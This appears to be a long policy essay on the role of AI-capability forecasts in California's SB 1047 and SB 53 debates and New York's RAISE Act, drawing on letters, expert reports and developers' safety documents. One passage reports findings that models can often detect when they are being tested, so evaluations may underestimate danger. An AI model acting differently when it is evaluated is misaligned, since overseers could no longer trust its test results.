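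Fining a company for a breach that hurt nobody is easiest to justify if the next model might be dangerous. A penalty that follows actual harm doesn't require a prediction of when harm will occur. By August, the bill's enforcement therefore depended less on the forecast than it had in the spring, but requiring tests of every covered model still made more sense to people who expected one of them to fail.

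On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this (Anthropic 2024). The letter is the source of the forecast of serious misuse in "as little as 1-3 years", or August 2025 to August 2027. But "as little as" makes these the earliest plausible dates, so a 2027 without serious misuse would not strictly refute the forecast. Kohler's summary, that the company expected frontier models to pose catastrophic risks "imminently", is stronger than what Amodei wrote.

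Anthropic also forecast in the letter that best practices might be well enough established "in as little as 2-3 years" for prescriptive rules to make sense, though this drew less attention. If both forecasts were right, dangerous models could arrive before anyone knew what to require of their developers. Fast progress makes a law urgent but also makes its details likely to be wrong, which Anthropic called the "key dilemma" of regulating AI. It therefore favored a law that required a safety process but left the content open.

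Amodei's first argument for the amended bill was that some companies had no safety protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped any of them from misleading the public about their tests. Requiring honesty, he argued, would be "a major improvement, with very little downside". This argument did not depend on a forecast of near-term AI capability. The forecast mattered more to his argument for *state* action. Anthropic conceded that Congress might be better placed to deal with national security, but feared that it would not act "in the necessary window of time". Without the forecast, there is no such window and much less risk in waiting for Congress.

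### Opponents who doubted the danger

Some opponents disputed the forecast itself, most directly the trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which asked for a veto on September 6. They called it "confounding" to regulate a technology that did not yet exist because of threats that "in no way appear to be imminent". They offered no evidence that the threats were not imminent. Wiener had never denied that the technology did not yet exist, since he had deliberately set the bill's threshold above every existing model.

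The California Chamber of Commerce also answered an argument for acting quickly that had been almost absent in the spring. It urged Newsom not to let the "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" hurry him, because California could still act the following year. *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (Pillay and Booth, 2024) explains that the worry arose because Republicans had pledged to reverse President Biden's executive order on AI if they won in November. This reason to hurry depended on the timing of the election, whatever anyone believed about the next models.

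NetChoice, a technology trade group, and seven other organizations called the harms "entirely theoretical". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) cited the fact that nobody had yet used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties, and a recent academic study which had concluded that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. The absence of past attacks doesn't show how near the danger was, because it would be expected whether the danger was one year away or fifty. The study's conclusion doesn't rule out mass casualties, because a model can help a person make a weapon without learning anything on its own or threatening humanity's survival.

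Lofgren made a more careful case in her August 7 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She objected that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. She found little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. She also cited a federal report from July that advised against restricting models with openly available weights for the time being and recommended monitoring them instead. Lofgren allowed that open models might prove dangerous enough to justify precautions, but she placed the burden of proof on those who wanted the law.

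After the amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, repeated that the law lacked an evidentiary basis "at this time" (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They preferred federal controls on the physical materials needed for weapons, and thought a state law would achieve little because a model posted elsewhere would reach California through the internet. In a footnote they cited a statistical analysis arguing that the "emergent" abilities of language models, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, are a mirage. They did not develop the point, but it may be the best available reply to Wiener's argument for the threshold, which was that individual abilities are hard to predict, so the next generation might bring a surprise. If abilities improve smoothly, researchers can see a dangerous one developing, and legislators have more time.

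Even so, Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's protection for whistleblowers and called its new public reporting requirements "a positive change" that would reveal more about frontier models and "their true risks". They could accept disclosure while thinking the case for catastrophe unproven, because disclosure would produce the evidence they found missing.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of machine learning, doubted the bill's premise, though his early objections were mainly to its remedy. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, written while the bill still contained the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, he argued that it should regulate applications rather than the technology. He objected that developers would have to declare under oath what harms a model might cause when leading researchers did not know, and he feared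 that open-source teams without lawyers would stop releasing models. After the veto, he criticized the premise more bluntly in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, dismissing "speculative risks that have little basis in science". His opposition had not softened when amendments removed the Division and the perjury clause, which suggests that the bill's details were never his only reason for opposing it.

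### Opponents who objected to the remedy

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024) that the bill would punish original developers for misuse they could not foresee, and that its cost threshold was arbitrary. She made no claim about timing. Her main concern was that the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would make programmers and students hesitate to build on an open model that its maker could delete. Bengio and Wiener replied, correctly, that the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which excludes a model that someone else has downloaded. Li's worry about liability was harder to dismiss, because a developer that fears lawsuits over other people's modifications can avoid them by not releasing the model openly.

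The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association focused on measurement, arguing in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill assumed standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse, and "that is simply not the case". A company cannot pass a test that nobody has devised, even under threat of liability. This objection applies equally whether dangerous models are near or far off. Wiener had told Lofgren that draft federal guidance already existed, and that legislators who waited for standards to become completely clear would never pass anything.

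The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) attacked the bill on August 2. It expected very fast growth, the opposite of what the California Chamber of Commerce had assumed. It said training compute was rising 4.1-fold a year, so the number of covered models would "likely at least triple within the year" and soon include those of many startups. The firm counted three models already over the threshold, but it used the bill's lower figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to further training of a model that was already covered. Gibson Dunn's lawyers also thought the next generation of models would most likely cross the threshold. Andreessen Horowitz did not discuss whether those models would be dangerous, but argued that making weapons of mass destruction was already a crime.

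The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the requirements "premature" without saying when dangerous models might appear. It also said they would duplicate federal work. OpenAI (2024) also preferred federal regulation. Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren and Eshoo, had urged a veto on August 15. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that developers could not reasonably be expected to "completely control what end users do".

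*In Support of SB 1047*, by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, answered OpenAI that almost everyone would prefer a federal law, but that there was "essentially no chance of it anytime soon". Aaronson thought that some other objections would count against any AI regulation, so those who raised them must either deny that humanlike AI is risky or oppose government intervention whatever the stakes. Anthropic, which refused to support the bill in July, fits neither description, since it expected dangerous models soon and wanted a law.

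Calling a law premature, or leaving it to Congress, assumes that the state has time to wait. These opponents did not explicitly dispute Anthropic's forecast range, but their position was harder to defend if that range was right. Li's complaint about open models and SIIA's about missing standards do not depend on this assumption.

### The votes and the veto message

The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate gave its final approval by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, both from Wiener's office. Only one senator had voted against it in the spring. The bill had become milder since then, so the added opposition was probably due more to the summer's campaign than to the text, though the tallies can't show which arguments changed votes. In both announcements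 Wiener described the bill as light-touch and gave no date by which he expected dangerous AI capabilities. After the Assembly vote he also stressed that the bill put into law what the largest companies had already promised to do.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to basing its threshold on cost and computing power. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, without considering whether the system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far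 and for not going far enough.

Ng read the message as a rejection of the premise, and parts of the text support that reading. Newsom refused to accept a law that had no "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI behind it. He contrasted the bill with others he had signed against "specific, known risks". He also praised federal work to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that also appears in Lofgren's letter of August 7. The law firm Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024) similarly describes his concern as one about burdens "untethered to specific, articulated risks".

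His objection about high-risk settings also suggests that he did not think the danger Wiener had in mind was close. The objection fits an AI system that screens job applicants or runs part of a power grid. But a model that helped someone make a pathogen would do it by answering questions, which is about as basic a function as a chatbot has. A governor who thought that danger was close would have had little reason to want lighter rules for basic functions.

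But Ng left out the sentences that count against his reading. Newsom disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also objected that the bill would miss small models that could be dangerous, which he would be unlikely to do if he thought catastrophe was science fiction.

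Those sentences support the other reading, on which Newsom accepted the premise and rejected only the bill's method. Wiener took some comfort in the governor's agreement that the risks were real. But the near-term capability premise is about when capabilities will arrive, and Newsom never addressed that. He said AI capabilities were growing at "an impressive pace", but he also called the technology "still in its infancy". His remark about not waiting for a catastrophe is the lead-time argument, which doesn't depend on a particular date.

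Newsom's veto is also some evidence of what he expected from the next generation of models. If those models might enable mass killing, a flawed law covering the largest of them would be better than no law for another year. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, objected on these grounds, warning that threats "may materialize quickly" and calling the veto a gamble. Newsom evidently thought a year's delay tolerable, but he may have reached that view without any forecast. He opens his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Gibson Dunn records that on September 17 he had worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry.

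Taken as a whole, the message suggests that Newsom accepted that the risk was real and that the law should come before a disaster, rejected size and cost as the trigger, and left the timing undecided. The "empirical trajectory analysis" he found missing from SB 1047 is an evidence-based forecast of AI capabilities. On the day of the veto, he announced that three experts, including Li, would help produce one.

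## California's expert report and SB 53, October 2024 to September 2025

### A report without a trajectory

Governor Gavin Newsom chose three experts when he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li had publicly opposed the bill. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes was the dean of computing at UC Berkeley. By December 2024 they had formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) and planned a draft, a round of comments and a final report by summer 2025.

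The group released the draft report on March 18, 2025. Its outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both written to Newsom in support of SB 1047. The group received more than 60 further submissions, mostly from universities, companies and nonprofits. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced the final version on June 17.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any particular bill but offered principles for writing one that do not depend on a forecast of AI capabilities. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, but their report doesn't contain one either. They wrote that experts disagree about whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that some evidence supports each view. Some experts thought the danger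 from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was decades away, while others believed that harm to society as a whole could come "within the next few months". Bommasani and colleagues did not choose between these views, and they left open when AGI might arrive and whether anyone can build it.

### The evidence dilemma

The method starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts led by Bengio. Early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence might make the risk impossible to reduce if capabilities suddenly leap.

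A rule is "unnecessary" if the danger never comes or comes decades later, and "ineffective" if the danger does come but the rule requires the wrong thing, such as a test that misses it. Fast progress makes an early rule less likely to be unnecessary but more likely to be ineffective, because people have had little time to learn what works. Anthropic had described much the same tension in its August 2024 letter to Newsom.

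Passing a law early is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that a dangerous capability arrives before a legislature could react to it, L is the loss the early law would then prevent, and C is the cost of the law. In a hypothetical case where a law costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage, p has to be above 1 percent. Someone who expects the danger in thirty years will put p close to zero. Supporters can argue that p is high, which requires a forecast, or write a law with a C low enough to pass the test even if p is small.

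However, a law that costs less usually prevents less harm. A company that publishes its safety plan can still release a dangerous model, so L falls along with C. The case for a disclosure law therefore depends on the further benefit of helping lawmakers find out what p is.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 16 hearing, quoted the dilemma to legislators in reply to critics who thought the evidence too thin to justify regulation. The staff also described Newsom's veto message as stressing the dilemma, although the passage they quoted from him doesn't mention it. The dilemma by itself favors neither side, so a critic could just as fairly have quoted the half about unnecessary measures.

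### Rules that produce evidence

Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that require companies to publish what they know, protect employees and outside researchers who reveal more, and collect reports of harm. Their argument for transparency has four steps:

1. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. A 2024 index of major developers gave them average scores of 47 percent for openness about risks, 31 percent for openness about how they reduce those risks, and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects on society.
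2. Companies with private knowledge of a danger have sometimes hidden it. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative.
3. Disclosure is fairly cheap, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use.
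4. Once the information is public, outsiders can check it, and lawmakers can judge whether stronger rules are necessary.

None of these steps requires the danger to be close. If it is distant, the published tests should show that, and lawmakers don't have to act. Some commenters objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil, since AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues replied that they weren't accusing AI companies of the same motives, and that it was too early to know whether the companies would keep their promises.

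Incident reporting, which aviation regulators and vaccine authorities already use, can reveal hazards that nobody thought to list in advance. Companies have to report only when something goes wrong, so the duty costs developers very little if no serious incident happens for twenty years. This makes it easy to defend under almost any timeline for AI capability. Bommasani and colleagues advised the state to begin with a short list of reportable harms and extend it later, and to make reporting compulsory for developers but voluntary for users.

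They acknowledged that compliance with reporting systems can be low even when the law requires reporting, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. A more basic difficulty is that the first incident reported may be the catastrophe itself, so incident reporting gives early warning only if it also covers near misses.

The report also argued that disclosure was not enough. Under the motto "trust but verify", it called for independent evaluators to check what companies published, partly because developers don't fully understand their own models. It rejected the view that only observed harm counts as evidence, arguing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. This answered opponents of SB 1047 who had pointed out that no general-purpose model had yet caused mass casualties.

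### The closing window

Bommasani and colleagues also warned in the report that the opportunity to govern AI well "may not remain open indefinitely", a lesson they drew from the history of the internet. Its designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another, and researchers were already calling for better security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place. By the time the internet became commercial, too many people depended on the insecure design for anyone to replace it.

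This kind of window closes because a technology becomes entrenched, so the warning belongs with the lead-time argument. California also faced a political deadline. Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* notes that the report appeared while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The proposed moratorium was a reason for California to hurry regardless of what anyone believed about the next models, but it differs from the reason that the internet's history supports.

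Bommasani and colleagues also made the warning conditional. They wrote that doing nothing now would have extremely serious consequences if the people who expect the most extreme risks are right, but they were "uncertain" whether those people were right. They came closer to a forecast of their own when discussing seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. The researchers thought society had "just a fraction of the time" to settle its rules for AI. They were describing the speed of change and gave no date for any dangerous ability.

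### New evidence between March and June

For the final version, Bommasani and colleagues added several paragraphs of new evidence about risk. They wrote that the evidence on weapons and on loss of control had grown even since the March draft. Most of what they cited on weapons and hacking came from the documents that companies publish with new models:

- In February 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might need stronger safeguards. The company reserved these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
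- In April OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that line "in the near future".
- Google found it possible that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro would, within "the next few months", significantly assist major cyberattacks and cut their cost about tenfold.
- In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

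These statements were more specific than anything Wiener had offered in 2024, and they came from the people who had tested the models. Developers have commercial reasons to play down danger, though they may also want to advertise how powerful their products are. Anthropic's February forecast could be checked within three months, and in a limited sense it came true. But saying that a danger can't be ruled out requires much less evidence than demonstrating it. Each company also judged its models against its own threshold, and none claimed that a model could already cause a catastrophe.

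Bommasani and colleagues also added that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a question-and-answer test, which measures knowledge that matters in a laboratory but not the ability to carry out the work. They reported that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so tests might underestimate the danger. They described such effects as "currently benign" but thought they might foreshadow harm. These additions strengthened the case that some dangerous abilities were close, but they still declined to give a timeline.

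### SB 53 grows and shrinks

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, while the working group was still writing its report. Until July, the bill mainly covered whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. The Senate approved that version 37 to 0. On July 8, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements that companies publish safety plans and report incidents, so the Senate vote isn't evidence of support for those requirements.

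At the July hearing, Wiener accepted amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, most of which made the bill stricter, and the committee passed it 10 to 0. By September 5, he had removed much of what the committee had added, and some of his own text, "to address opposition concerns", as the committee put it that month.

| | July 8 | After the July hearing | September 5 |
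|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if yearly revenue exceeds $100 million | The same, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or $1 billion |
| Independent audit | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
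| Telling the state when a model first reaches the developer's own danger threshold | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Reporting the theft of a model's weights | Always | Always | Only if death or injury results |
| Assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models | Public | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
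| Highest civil penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

The September cuts removed some of the evidence that the working group had wanted the state to collect. Incident reporting is useful because it captures near misses, such as the theft of a model's weights that has not yet hurt anyone. The state would also have learned about new capabilities before anyone misused them if developers had to report when a model first crossed a danger threshold. If legislators had been confident that such capabilities were months away, they would have had more reason to keep this requirement than any other reporting requirement.

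The audit requirement was weaker evidence of urgency even while it lasted. The committee's staff compared unaudited developers to students who grade their own exams, and argued that accountability shouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe. But they delayed the first audits until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. The staff also cited a projection that some models in 2030 would use about 100 times as much training compute as the largest in 2026. The delay makes sense for building an auditing market, but much less sense for protecting against the next generation of models.

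The revenue threshold also departed from the working group's advice. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against exempting developers by size because small companies can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They had also advised against relying on training compute alone, which they thought worked best as a first filter. The committee cited the advice about compute when it added the revenue threshold. Under the September text, a company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned no more than $500 million a year would have to report incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework. A company that had trained only smaller models would have neither duty, even if those models were dangerous.

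### The findings, clause by clause

The July findings, after the committee's edits, had fourteen clauses. Most closely follow principles from the working group's report. Sorted by the five kinds of reason, they look like this:

| Clause | What it covers | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a), (b) | California's lead in AI, and AI's possible benefits | None; background |
| (c), (d) | The working group's principles, and the need to balance benefits and risks | No date |
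| (e) | Developers' existing promises to write safety protocols and release risk assessments | No date |
| (f), (g), (h) | What companies know and the public doesn't, and how transparency helps | No date |
| (i), (j) | The value of whistleblowers, public information and incident reports | No date |
| (k) | "Growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks | Present evidence, with an undated forecast |
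| (l) | A "rapidly evolving" frontier that policymakers need to track | Lead-time argument |
| (m) | Smaller companies' models, which may become dangerous "in the future" | Undated forecast |
| (n) | The intent to create transparency, and developers' duty to take care | No date |

No clause gives a date or refers to a closing political window. Clause (m) reverses the lead-time argument by stating that further legislation may be needed once smaller companies' models become dangerous. Clause (i) repeats a sentence from the working group's report but omits third-party evaluations, which the original listed alongside whistleblower protections and public information.

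The legislature weakened clause (k) before the bill became law. The July draft referred to "growing evidence" that advanced systems could have catastrophic capabilities. The enacted text refers instead to "concern", which the legislature could express without deciding whether the evidence was sound.

The committee deleted one clause stating that a threshold of 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier" and covers only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. It probably did so because the new revenue threshold had made the clause out of date. But the clause reflects an important change from 2024, when Wiener had said that models of this size did not yet exist. His forecast about size had come true, so SB 53 could regulate models that companies were already training.

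### What supporters and opponents said

Wiener relied on the working group's authority in his statement for the July hearing, saying its report had "emphasized the growing evidence" for severe harms such as biological attacks. He left out a word, since the report says "unclear but growing evidence". The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote with a coalition of allied groups and quoted the whole phrase, saying that SB 53 would both address these risks and "gather more evidence about" them. It also argued that developers had themselves warned of serious risks, that no law required them to report serious incidents, and that the bill required little beyond what they already did voluntarily. None of these arguments depends on when the danger will arrive. Wiener's September statement no longer mentioned the growing evidence. It listed the bill's provisions and concluded that safety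 "does not stifle success".

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed as a supporter of SB 53 in September. The committee took the bill's $100 million revenue threshold from a transparency proposal that Anthropic published on July 7. The final bill resembled the alternative to SB 1047 that Anthropic had proposed a year earlier, but it left out the liability for catastrophes that the company had wanted as the main deterrent. In 2024 Anthropic already expected dangerous models soon, yet it stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, the stricter bill. It therefore probably supported SB 53 more because the requirements were lighter than because of any change in its forecast.

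Newsom signed the bill on September 29. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), he said the law would build public trust "as this emerging technology rapidly evolves" while the industry continued to thrive. Wiener spoke of "commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk". According to the release, the law was particularly important because the federal government had failed to enact a comprehensive AI policy, a reason that would apply however quickly AI advanced. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report and described AI as being on a "long journey of development", which does not suggest an emergency.

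Among the remaining opponents, the Chamber of Progress came closest to disputing the forecast. In its July letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the group said the bill covered "hypothetical scenarios" that might not reflect what AI can really do, and would divert developers from "actual, demonstrable harms". This objection carries less weight against SB 53 than against SB 1047, because a developer that considers a scenario unrealistic can say so and explain why in its published protocol, and the bill doesn't dictate how much testing is enough. The group also objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the July text did not contain.

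In 2024 the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had told Newsom that the threats did not appear imminent. In 2025 it complained that SB 53 failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". The complaint may have been a tactic for attacking the threshold, but it made the danger harder for the coalition to deny. The coalition now also cited the working group as an authority, and asked the legislature to cover only risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines.

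Its other objections concerned how the bill would work. The coalition thought a compute threshold would soon be obsolete, and it compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting the positions of its cameras online. It also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations. None of these objections depended on how soon dangerous models might arrive. Several of the September cuts partly addressed them, but the coalition still opposed the bill unless it was amended further.

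### Where the forecast went

The evidence that dangerous capabilities were near was stronger in 2025 than in 2024, but the official case for SB 53 relied on it less. The clearest sign is that SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing a model they considered dangerous if the risk was unreasonable, while the July 8 text of SB 53 would have let them release one that posed a catastrophic risk if they published their reasons. Unlike a ban, a duty to explain can be useful even if dangerous models never appear, because it can inform the public about harmless ones.

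The forecast remained in the committee's background material and did not move into the preamble either, apart from undated and increasingly cautious clauses about catastrophic risk. The passage on AGI, which includes the remark that "the finish line may not be far away", is the same in the July and September analyses, although the bill shrank considerably between them. Even that passage is less immediate than it sounds, because Sam Altman's "few thousand days", counted from September 2024, would last until December 2032 if "a few thousand" means 3,000.

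The company statements from the spring were much closer to the near-term capability premise. The committee's staff quoted both Google's "next few months" and OpenAI's "near future", but used the quotations to show that developers measure danger with thresholds, and concluded that developers should publish them. The final law kept this idea by requiring large developers to describe how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do about it. SB 53 also kept the figure of 10^26 operations, which SB 1047 had used as a guess at where danger might begin, but uses it to decide which companies must explain where they think danger begins. Lawmakers therefore didn't have to agree on when any model would become dangerous.

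The evidence of danger grew between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53, but SB 53 also imposed much lighter duties. Either change could have been enough to win his signature, so it is unclear from the two decisions whether the stronger evidence persuaded him.

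## New York's RAISE Act, March 2025 to early 2026

### A draft for models that did not exist

Assembly Member Alex Bores gave the leading AI companies an early draft of a New York bill in the autumn of 2024, around the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a second draft that December, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* describes an unpublished version in which Bores kept SB 1047's safety plans and outside audits but left out its shutdown requirement, new state board and public computing cluster. "We're not talking about any model that exists right now," Bores said.

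Like Wiener in early 2024, Bores focused on the size of models, and his draft used SB 1047's thresholds for compute and training cost. He described the covered models as "on the edge of what we can build and what we understand", and added that "there is risk in that". This reason for caution would apply in any year, since there will always be such an edge, and it doesn't indicate when the danger will arrive. In the same article, Scott Kohler, who had followed SB 1047 for the Carnegie Endowment, said future debates needed more clarity about how severe, likely and imminent the harms were.

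State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version in March 2025. By June the sponsors had removed the audits and the whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that Bores explained the whistleblower cut by saying New York labor law already covered most of the conduct in that section. New York's legislature passed the bill without third-party checks on developers, days before California's expert report recommended such checks.

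In May, the sponsors responded to a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. They wrote in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes, 2025) that AI was "a rapidly-evolving force", and that nobody could declare it safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade. This lead-time argument assumes that AI will change a good deal within ten years, but it doesn't depend on when any particular dangerous ability will arrive. The sponsors also warned that AI systems can discriminate and manipulate, although their bill addressed neither.

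### "Near-future" systems

Both houses passed the bill on June 12, 2025 (Plural Policy, *S 6953*, 2025). That day Gounardes compared a powerful AI without safeguards to a car without seat belts or airbags (*Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). Below his statement, his office cited as evidence of danger people who had used American models for surveillance in China, for scams based in Cambodia and in a "global cybercrime network". These abuses were real, but the bill addressed only weapons of mass destruction and AI that commits serious crimes with no meaningful human intervention.

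Gounardes's office made a more direct forecast by citing the *International AI Safety Report*. According to the office, the report's experts had warned that "near-future AI systems" may lead to large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control over AI. Like Wiener's case for SB 1047, this is a weak form of the near-term capability premise.

The list of dangers comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but Gounardes's office added the phrase "near-future AI systems". The report said that evidence of these risks was "gradually emerging" as AI became more capable. It noted, without taking a side, that some experts thought such risks were "decades away", while others thought AI could cause harm on the scale of a whole society "within the next few years".

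Their view also varied from one danger to another:

- **Biological attacks.** One AI system had sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access. Actually making a weapon still took substantial further resources and expertise.
- **Hacking.** Current systems could handle tasks of low and medium complexity, and it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.
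- **Loss of control.** Experts broadly agreed that current AI was not capable of it. Some thought it implausible within the next several years and some thought it likely. Others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.
- **Jobs.** Many economists expected new jobs to offset the losses partly or completely. The RAISE Act had nothing to do with employment in any case.

The sponsors' wording is firmer than their source because it presents one side of a disagreement as the experts' warning. But the experts did write that some of the risks they covered "might materialise in the next few years". The assessment had also moved in the sponsors' direction. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an earlier version, listed the same dangers as ones that "could emerge" and called their likelihood "debated".

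### "On the cusp"

Gounardes's office cited OpenAI more accurately. It said OpenAI had found that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. OpenAI (2025) made both statements in April in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI also considered the risk from experts "limited" because they already knew so much, and it judged that neither model had reached its "High" threshold for biological danger. A model reaches that threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

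OpenAI's judgement rested on written tests with mixed results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Long questions on the five stages of making a biological threat | Versions trained to answer even unsafe requests scored above 20 percent on every stage; the versions meant for release consistently refused to help with operational planning |
| 108 questions on fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | Every version scored below the 54 percent that 19 PhD scientists achieved by consensus, and all but one scored below the median scientist's 42 percent |
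| Questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Both models beat a score of 63 percent, the 80th percentile among PhD experts, but neither reached the experts' consensus score of 80 percent |
| 350 questions on troubleshooting virus experiments | Both models beat the human average of 40 percent, but so did the older GPT-4o |

None of these tests involved a novice in a laboratory. "On the cusp" was OpenAI's interpretation of the scores, and the company had already used the phrase to describe an earlier product. But OpenAI had better access to the models than anyone else and little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger.

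Gounardes's office left out the evidence that would have helped it most, OpenAI's forecast that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". Fortune (2025) reported a week after the vote that OpenAI's executives expected upcoming models to trigger the high-risk classification. On July 22, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that the company was treating its new ChatGPT Agent as High in biology because it could potentially help a novice cause severe harm. By OpenAI's own classification, its forecast had come true in about three months, although saying that a model could potentially help a novice is well short of demonstrating that it can.

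### A window that "may close soon"

The sponsors did not use this news. On August 21 they issued *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), which was mainly about Europe. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. The sponsors argued that this disproved the claim that advanced developers could not operate under rules like those in the RAISE Act. Their argument is about whether developers can meet the Act's duties, and it does not depend on how soon AI becomes more capable.

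In the background section, Gounardes's office repeated the line about "near-future" systems and dropped the passage about OpenAI. It also claimed a "growing consensus among experts" that the policy window for severe risks "may close soon". The only support it quoted was a statement in California's expert report that the opportunity to govern AI effectively "may not remain open indefinitely".

This wording departs further from its source than the line about near-future systems. The source said the window won't stay open indefinitely, which could mean decades, while the sponsors said it may close soon. One report is also thin evidence of a growing consensus, and its warning was conditional and concerned a technology becoming entrenched, not the arrival of a dangerous model. So between June and August the sponsors replaced a specific and fairly accurate claim about capability with a vaguer one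 about policy, just as the evidence for the capability claim was getting stronger.

### Bores's case without a date

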